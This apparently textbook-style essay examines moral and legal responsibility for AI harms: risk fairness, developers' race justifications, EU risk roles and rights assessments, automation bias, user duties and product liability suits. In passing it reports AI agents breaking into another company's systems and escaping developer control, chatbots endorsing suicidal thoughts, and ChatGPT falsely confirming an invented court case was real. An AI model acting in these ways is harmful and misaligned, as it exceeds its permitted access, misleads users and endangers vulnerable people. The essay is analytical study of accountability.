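A developer might foresee a risk, test for it and disclose it, and still do wrong by imposing it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk by others. The right cannot be absolute, because even careful driving puts strangers at some risk. Hansson therefore allows an exception where the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each also gains from being able to drive.

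This can give a different answer from weighing total costs against total benefits. Suppose the loan-screening tool saves each of a million successful borrowers $100 a year, and a wrongful rejection costs a seasonal worker $3,000:

benefit: 1,000,000 × $100 = $100 million

harm: 20,000 × $3,000 = $60 million.

The tool produces a net gain of $40 million, so it passes a test of total costs and benefits. But a creditworthy seasonal worker has a 40% chance of wrongful rejection and a 60% chance of the saving:

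0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $3,000 = −$1,140.

On average, each seasonal worker loses $1,140 so that other borrowers can save $100. The tool fails Hansson's test, and the software firm cannot justify it by pointing to the total.

Suppose the banks now have a person review every seasonal worker's application, at a cost of $40 each, or $2 million in all. If this reduces wrongful rejections from 20,000 to 1,000, the chance of one falls to 2%:

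0.98 × $100 − 0.02 × $3,000 = $38.

Seasonal workers now gain on average too. A thousand people still lose, but the system they took part in gave them better prospects than they would have had without it.

Consent could also justify imposing a risk, but it provides little justification when nearly every bank uses the tool, because an applicant can then avoid the tool only by not borrowing. It also provides little justification for catastrophic risks from AI, which fall even on people who never use it.

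Hansson's test also has problems. Analysts have to decide which groups to compare, and if they divide people finely enough, they will probably find a group that loses from almost any useful technology. People also disagree about what makes a system fair. But the test requires a developer to find out who bears the risk, which a single total can hide.

### "Someone else would build it"

Developers of frontier models often admit that their work imposes serious risks but argue that a less careful company would build the same systems if they stopped. Thompson discussed a version of this excuse among public officials and did not accept it. The fact that someone else would have taken an official's place does not change what the official did.

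But the argument can also be a justification, a claim that taking part is right because it makes the outcome better. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. A person who cares only about results should want George to accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

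Anthropic gives a justification of this kind. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. Other companies can copy its published safety methods. Amodei also asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Another of Amodei's reasons is the worry that authoritarian states might otherwise lead in AI.

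Amodei concedes that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The justification therefore depends on which effect is larger. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without the company. Its influence on rivals reduces this by 2 percentage points, its effect on the pace of the race adds 1.5 points, and its own models add 1 point:

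10 − 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 10.5%.

The company has made the world slightly more dangerous. If its influence had lowered the risk by 3 percentage points instead of 2, the risk would be 9.5% and the company would have made the world safer. Nobody has measured these effects, so neither Anthropic nor an outsider can confirm the justification.

The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and quietly weakening its safety pledges. They want people to reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it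 Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement appeared the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion.

A company can be inconsistent and still reduce the total risk, so the charge that Anthropic is racing towards a danger it warns about does not refute Amodei's argument. The charge about weaker pledges is more damaging, because the argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would replace it. But the signatories do not compare Anthropic with its rivals, and it could be "not a safe AI company" and still be the safest of them.

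The claim that others would continue anyway can also be disputed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that no AI future is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A company's participation can make the race harder to stop. If five developers each say that the other four would carry on, each may be right, even though all five could slow down together. In *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center for AI Safety describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments again.

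Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. This is one person's judgement, but Anthropic has also delayed training a model and let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Both measures required some sacrifice, and the evaluators may in time show whether Anthropic is as careful as it claims.

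Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei's proposals for laws that would slow all developers are a step in that direction, but Soares still thinks Anthropic's behaviour does not match its leaders' own view of the danger. A company that justifies its work by the lack of a better alternative has a strong duty to help create one, and it loses much of its justification if it resists rules that would also bind its rivals.

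### Named roles inside a company

Within a single company, a practical remedy for the problem of many hands is to decide in advance who has which duty. Commitment 8 of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to do this for systemic risks. It divides the work into four roles, which Heron's developer might fill as follows.

| Role | Task | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
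| Risk ownership | Manage the risks from a model and respond to incidents | The head of research or of products |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Give the board an independent view of whether the arrangements work | An internal auditor, perhaps with outside help |

The Code might not require Heron's developer to treat wrongful loan rejections as a systemic risk, but the example shows how the roles work together. Complaints that the model wrongly rejects seasonal workers reach the head of products, who has to decide whether to correct it. The chief risk officer sees that 30 banks have made the same complaint and objects when the correction is late. An auditor then finds that nobody checked how the model handles irregular income, and the board committee asks why. If the problem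 continues, each of these people can be asked about a specific decision.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) sets out how to interpret these duties. It focuses on the four roles because companies most need clarification there, and it turns the legal analysis into priorities and a detailed checklist. The interpretation starts from the Code's wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure. It also draws on the EU law principles that duties should be proportionate and rules should have a practical effect.

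The principle of practical effect matters because a company could satisfy the wording by giving someone a title but no authority. That person would lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, and might serve mainly as someone to blame. The Code therefore requires companies to give people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. It also requires them to promote a healthy risk culture, so that those people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates company policies on similar features, including a risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee.

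Named roles help less when the harm involves several companies, because each holder answers only for their own company. A regulator or the banks' trade association would have to give someone the job of comparing rejections across all 400 banks, and access to the banks' records.

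## What do organisations and individuals who use AI owe to others?

A bank cannot compare rejections across the 400 banks that use the same loan-screening tool, but it knows its own applicants better than the developer of the underlying model does. Deployers generally know whose lives a system will affect, how staff will use its output and what happens to someone after a wrong decision. They also choose how much the system may do without a person's approval. Simons and colleagues think AI governance has neglected these choices. One reason they give is that few companies can train leading models, and governments can detect and restrict the computing power this requires, whereas many firms can turn a finished model into a product.

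### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even if they use AI to reject job applicants, which is a considerable gap given the evidence on shared hiring tools. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

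The European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026. The draft turns the six points in Article 27 into questions. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version.

FRA (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, names decisions about public benefits as a sensitive use of AI. Suppose a public agency receives 200,000 claims for housing benefit a year. It wants to use a tool, built on Heron, that flags claims that may contain errors or fraud. The agency's answers might begin like this:

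1. Process: the tool reads every new claim. If it flags one, the agency withholds payment until a caseworker has reviewed the claim.
2. Period and frequency: the agency will use the tool every working day for three years, on about 800 claims a day.
3. People affected: claimants and their children, especially people with irregular incomes, disabilities or a poor command of the language.
4. Specific risks: a wrong flag delays a payment by six weeks, and some families fall behind with the rent or lose their homes.
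5. Human oversight: trained caseworkers review each flagged claim, following the supplier's instructions.
6. If something goes wrong: claimants can complain and get an emergency payment, and a named official can switch the tool off.

Describing the risks takes the most work. Suppose the agency tries the tool on last year's claims. It flags 10,000, but only 1,500 contain a real fault, so 8,500 households would have waited six weeks for money the agency owed them. The tool flags 20% of claimants with irregular incomes (4,000 of 20,000), but only 3.3% of the others (6,000 of 180,000). A developer that tested Heron on general questions could not have found either problem.

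The agency then has to judge how serious each risk is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects that is in line with the AI Act but is not official guidance. The method uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Averaging could mislead the agency. If it scored the danger to social assistance at 4 and the dangers to privacy and free expression at 1 each, the average would be 2, which looks mild even though some families could be left unable to pay their rent.

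The agency must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update its answers when the facts change. Article 27 does not require the agency to wait for approval. In similar cases, the agency may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. This saves work, but an assessment done in a city where most people have steady jobs would not show the problem with irregular incomes.

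The people affected may have little say. A&O Shearman describes consulting them as a recommendation. It adds that the European Parliament's 2023 version required more detail on harm to marginalised people and on plans to reduce it. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, asked for meaningful public consultation on the template, which the Commission has now begun. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) are concerned with people who belong to more than one vulnerable group. For example, the housing tool might treat disabled claimants and migrants acceptably on average but delay the claims of many disabled migrants.

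Kumar points out in *The FRIA is coming* that organisations can usually describe an AI system and its purpose but are less certain what it can access once they connect it to their other systems. If the housing tool can also search the agency's email or medical files, the agency has to assess that access too.

### NIST and ISO guidance

Organisations not covered by Article 27 can use voluntary guidance. Khlaaf distinguishes risk management, a continuous process for a whole organisation, from risk assessment, which identifies, evaluates and reports the risks of a system. People often confuse the two. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, covers risk management. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on assessing a system's effects on people and society.

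| | Article 27 | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | Effects of one high-risk system on fundamental rights | AI risks to people, organisations and the environment | Benefits and harms of one system for individuals, groups and society |
| When | Before first use, with updates | Throughout the system's life | At points the organisation chooses, and again after important changes |
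| By whom | Certain deployers | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Any organisation that develops or uses AI |
| Binding? | Yes, from December 2027 | No | No |

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) summarises the NIST framework's four functions. For the housing agency, "govern" would mean naming the official who is accountable for the tool, and "map" would mean finding out who claims benefits and how a delay affects them. "Measure" would produce the figure of 8,500 wrong flags. "Manage" would mean acting on that figure, for example by continuing to pay claimants during the review. ISO/IEC 42005 would help with the mapping and also covers foreseeable misuse, such as managers using the flags to meet a savings target.

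Neither document limits the number of wrong flags, so an agency could follow both and still accept all 8,500. Canada's government goes further for its own departments. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a compulsory questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about reducing it. The answers place each automated decision system on one of four levels. At the highest level, a department needs outside review and a person who can override the system. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, can suspend projects that ignore the process.

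### Do people notice AI errors?

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Developers must design the systems so that these people can understand their limits, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. At the housing agency, a caseworker needs the claimant's documents, the reason for the flag, enough time, and a manager who does not object when staff disagree with the tool.

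Even experts find this hard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 scans but wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20% correctly, and the most experienced 46%. The experiment does not show how often they would have misjudged the same scans unaided, so the suggestions may not explain the whole gap.

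A more accurate tool may make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put less effort into reviewing the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI.

The agency can test its oversight by falsely flagging 100 sound claims and adding them to the caseworkers' files. If caseworkers clear only 40, they would probably miss about 60% of the 8,500 wrong flags, or 5,100 households. Green (2022) reviews 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concludes that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed tool look acceptable. Green wants agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a tool.

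### What individuals owe

An individual user usually affects fewer people than an agency does, but four duties are hard to dispute:

- Verify. People who pass on AI output for others to rely on should check it against something other than the AI, and check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm.
- Disclose. Users should mention AI when it would reasonably change how someone treats the result. A teacher marking an essay needs to know that a chatbot wrote it, but a colleague does not need to know that one corrected the spelling in an email.
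- Do not misuse. The users who asked Grok to undress women in photographs knew what they were asking for, and they could have prevented the harm by doing nothing.
- Report harm. A teacher who sees an AI tutor explain percentages wrongly should tell someone who can correct it. The teacher sees one case, but the developer can find out whether other schools have the same problem.

### Invented citations in court

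Courts already enforce the duty to verify. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

Some courts now impose much heavier penalties. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that Israel's High Court rebuked a lawyer for relying on invented material.

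The barrister Matthew Lee tracks UK cases of false citations linked to AI. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases by 28 October 2026, up from 76 on 3 September (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026), an increase of about three a week. The count includes only cases that somebody noticed, and part of the growth may come from people looking harder for them.

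These errors also harm others. Opposing lawyers and judges spend hours looking for decisions that do not exist. If a judge misses an invented case and repeats it in a ruling, lawyers in later cases may cite that ruling in good faith.

Training does not guarantee that people check AI output. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that some quotations in a filing did not exist, the lawyer deleted only the quotation marks, so the corrected filing still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm.

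### Contributions too small to notice

A false citation has an identifiable author, but it is harder to say whether someone can be at fault for a contribution that nobody would notice. Suppose 10 million people in one country start getting all their news from a single chatbot. Newspapers lose the income that pays for reporters, and if the chatbot leaves out a story or gets one wrong, all 10 million people miss the story or see the same error. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC checked about 3,000 answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and found a significant problem in 45%. Newer models may do better, but whatever the error rate, one reader going back to a newspaper would make no detectable difference.

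The philosopher Derek Parfit described a starker version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. When all of them press their buttons, every victim is in agony, although no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit argued that pressing the button is still wrong, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

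In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan offers an explanation that looks only at each act's consequences. If nobody's contribution ever made a difference, all the contributions together could not make one either, so some of them must trigger a change. People who do not know whether theirs will do so should consider the average effect. Suppose a local newspaper dismisses one reporter for every 500 subscribers it loses, and a reporter's work is worth $100,000 a year to the town. A reader who cancels has a 1 in 500 chance of triggering a dismissal, so the expected loss to the town is

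$100,000 ÷ 500 = $200 a year.

If the subscription costs $150, the reader saves less than the town can expect to lose.

In a reply to Kagan, also from 2011, Julia Nefsky denies that such a trigger must exist. "Severe pain" has no sharp boundary, so a large difference between the first button press and the last does not prove that any single press made a difference that matters. The same is true of a public debate that gradually narrows. Even where triggers exist, the average can mislead. If the newspaper's owner will cover the loss of another 3,000 subscribers, the next reader who cancels almost certainly triggers nothing.

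Nefsky gave a different answer in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). An act can help bring about a result if the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Reading a second news source helps as long as a country could still keep a variety of sources but could lose it because too few people use them. This reason to read a second source disappears once the last newspaper is certain to close.

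Nefsky's account fits the news example better than Kagan's, because no one can say how many readers a healthy public debate needs. But it does not determine how much each person should do. It supports a modest duty to check important stories against other sources, especially before voting or sharing them, and gives little reason to blame someone who asks a chatbot for the football results.

### Do user duties blame the wrong people?

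Readers usually cannot see what a chatbot leaves out. Its developer can test for omissions and add links to other sources, which changes what all 10 million readers see. Telling readers to be more careful may therefore shift blame to the people with the least information and power. Simons and colleagues raised the same worry about asking society to become more resilient.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who can absorb the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been watching a video on a phone, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while the car drove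 itself.

In principle, users' duties do not reduce developers' duties. A lawyer who checks citations, for example, does not relieve the developer of its duty to reduce hallucinations. But a caseworker who has three minutes per claim cannot provide the oversight that the agency promises in its policy, and giving people a duty they cannot perform only determines who will be blamed when something goes wrong.

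### Knowledge, control and cost

These cases suggest that people have a duty to act against a harm if they know about it or could easily find out, if they can help to prevent it, and if the burden of acting is reasonable compared with the harm. They also suggest that anyone who limits another person's knowledge, control or time takes over whatever part of the duty that person can no longer perform.

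Comparing the cost of checking AI output with the expected harm to others can help users decide whether they owe a check. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to look up each of 20 citations, which costs $500 at $300 an hour. If there is a 10% chance that at least one is invented, and an invented citation costs other people $20,000, the expected harm is $2,000, so the lawyer should check. Someone who uses a chatbot to choose a film doesn't owe anyone a check, because a bad choice would only spoil their own evening.

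| Who | Knowledge | Control | Cost of acting | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Can look up every case | Decides what to file | Under two hours | Check every citation |
| Caseworker with three minutes per claim | Sees little of the evidence | Can override, if managers allow it | High | Report doubts and obvious errors |
| Housing agency | Can test the tool on old claims | Can change or stop the tool | Moderate | Test the tool and the oversight, and limit the harm from delays |
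| Benefit claimant | Cannot see how the tool works | Almost none | High | Answer the agency's questions honestly |
| News reader | Can compare sources | Very little alone | A few minutes | Check important stories elsewhere |
| Chatbot's developer | Can test answers and study use | Can change every reader's answers | Low per reader | Test news answers and show sources |

The rule explains why the court could reasonably penalise the lawyer in Brinsa's account and not the firm. The firm had provided the policy and the training, and the lawyer had been told exactly what was wrong. If the firm had instead demanded 30 briefs a week and left no time for checking, it would have taken over much of the duty.

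People will still disagree about how much sacrifice is reasonable to prevent harm, particularly when the harm would fall on someone else. A caseworker who could lose their job for overruling the tool too often risks a great deal to spare a stranger six weeks without rent money. Under the rule, most of the duty to prevent that harm falls on the manager who made overruling risky, but the manager may still refuse to accept it.

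## Who is legally liable when deployed AI causes harm?

Liability law determines who must compensate an injured person. A court can order people or their employer to pay even if they don't accept a moral duty, which gives companies a reason to prevent injuries they would have to pay for. Liability law works best when one product injures one person, so it suits cases like a chatbot giving wrong medical advice better than most systemic harms.

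### What a claimant has to prove

An injured person can usually bring a claim on one of three grounds.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Example without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | A surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | A phone charger explodes |
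| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the harm | Blasting at a quarry cracks a neighbour's wall |

Product liability is usually strict, meaning a manufacturer can be liable for a defect however careful it was. But the claimant has to prove the defect. In American cases about a product's design, this often means showing that a safer design was feasible, which brings the claim closer to negligence. English and American courts generally require the claimant to show that each point is more likely true than not, while some courts elsewhere in Europe require greater certainty.

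### A wrong answer from a hospital's chatbot

Suppose a European hospital offers its patients a chatbot that a software firm built on Heron. A patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot says yes, although taking the two drugs together increases the risk of internal bleeding. The patient takes ibuprofen for a week, has a serious bleed and loses €30,000 in earnings.

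The claim against the hospital would be for negligence, since hospitals owe their patients a duty of care. The patient's lawyer would ask whether the hospital had tested the chatbot on common combinations of medicines and whether it ignored earlier complaints. The hospital might point to a notice telling patients to check with a pharmacist. That would be a weak defence if the hospital had encouraged patients to ask the chatbot about their medicines.

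The patient could sue the software firm, claiming that the chatbot was a defective product. A chatbot for hospital patients that misses a well-known drug interaction is probably less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if the firm tested it carefully.

The claim against Heron's developer is the hardest, because the patient has to show that the model itself was defective. If Heron answers correctly when given a list of the patient's medicines, but the software firm never supplied the list, the fault lies in the firm's design. If Heron gets the drug interaction wrong even with the list, the claim against the developer is stronger.

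California courts already have similar cases in which no hospital or software firm stands between the developer and the patient. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that the chatbot's advice led a man to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

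### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. One of its explanatory paragraphs classes developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still covers products that came onto the market earlier.

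If the hospital's chatbot is new enough, the patient's claim could go as follows:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a copy of the conversation and medical records.
2. The court orders the software firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential.
3. If the firm does not comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the chatbot obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
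4. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the bleed if bleeding is typical of such a defect.
5. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The firm can try to rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The defence could apply to unexpected behaviour by a new model, but doctors have long known about this drug interaction. The firm cannot escape liability merely because the defect arose after release if it controlled updates and the defect was caused by an update or the lack of a necessary one.

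The software firm is liable for defects in the components it chose, including Heron. If Heron was defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either the firm or Heron's developer, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other. Heron's developer has a defense if it proves that the defect came from the chatbot's design. No contract between the two companies can reduce what they owe the patient.

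The hospital may also count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the chatbot. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so a seasonal worker would get nothing under it if a bank's tool wrongly refused them a loan.

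Hugging Face also could not have used the directive after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Only natural persons can claim for their injuries, and a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It would also have covered harms other than injury and property damage, so it could have helped people who lost a job or a loan, where national law allowed such claims.

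The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Some members of the European Parliament objected, but in May the Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the text, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports. In December, the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Fault-based claims therefore generally depend on each country's own law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains.

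The attacks by AI agents in 2026 revived the dispute. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Socialists called for the return of the withdrawn directive, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Commission blamed the withdrawal on reluctance among national governments and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports an objection from Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, that its fines punish companies without compensating victims.

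Benifei's objection is strongest for harm during tests, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover, and for financial loss. It is weaker for the hospital's patient, who can already use the new rules on evidence.

Britain left the EU before the directive was revised, and its own product liability law dates from 1987. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted inadequate redress among the gaps in British law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists uncertain liability and the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause among the problems. It recommends a new AI bill with protections along the whole supply chain and a single regulator. The committee's chair said people should have ways to seek redress when something goes wrong.

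### American lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of these cases to produce an important ruling. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, which had links to the company's technology and founders.

The companies argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also let the claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle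 in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions about a general-purpose chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They say OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies causing the death. It says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help and that he breached the terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

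This defence makes causation a central dispute. A jury might find that a suicide had several causes, including an illness that began before the conversations, but a contributing cause can be enough for liability. The breach of terms may also give OpenAI little protection if it could foresee that distressed teenagers would ignore them.

In early 2026, a California court brought *Raine* and about a dozen other cases together so that one judge could manage their shared questions. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The judge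 approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and the litigation could last for years.

A related federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself raises the question of what a developer owes to people its users harm. In April, the judge refused to dismiss the case or pause it while the state cases continue, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

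The White House wants to rely on liability lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. But experts doubt that American law covers agents that escape their developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

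### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

A government agency can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, CBS News reported in October (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly wants documents on the incidents, the companies' safeguards and their privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

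The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices. If a company knowingly overstated its safeguards, that could be deceptive even if nobody was hurt. An investigation does not establish that either company broke the law. If one did, the FTC could order it to change its practices, but a 2021 Supreme Court ruling limits the agency's power to obtain money for victims.

### Why courts handle systemic harm badly

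Many systemic harms are too small to justify individual lawsuits, or go unnoticed by their victims. A seasonal worker who loses $3,000 because of a loan-screening tool's mistake may not know about the mistake, and the expert evidence needed to sue could cost more than the loss. A group action can combine 20,000 such losses into one $60 million claim. But if people lose trust in public information, there may be no measurable individual loss to claim for, and most courts would not recognise a pupil's failure to learn to write an essay as an injury.

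Causes are also uncertain. Suppose 100,000 patients on blood thinners use the hospital's chatbot, and 300 of them would have had a serious bleed anyway. Because of its advice, 500 do. For any one of them, the chance that the chatbot was the cause is

(500 − 300) ÷ 500 = 40%.

If claimants must show that causation is more likely than not and statistics are their only evidence, all 500 lose, although the chatbot injured 200 of them, because the chance that it caused any one claimant's bleed is only 40%. With 700 bleeds, that chance would be 57% and all 700 could win, including the 300 who would have bled anyway. The EU's presumption of causation might help the 500, but the defendant could use the same statistics to rebut it.

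Finally, a disaster may cost more than the company responsible can pay. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A safeguard that costs $50 million would halve that chance. For society, it prevents $500 million of expected harm:

0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million.

But the company can lose only what it has, so it saves only

0.5% × $2 billion = $10 million.

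Even if courts worked perfectly, the company would save money by leaving out the safeguard.

### Proposed remedies

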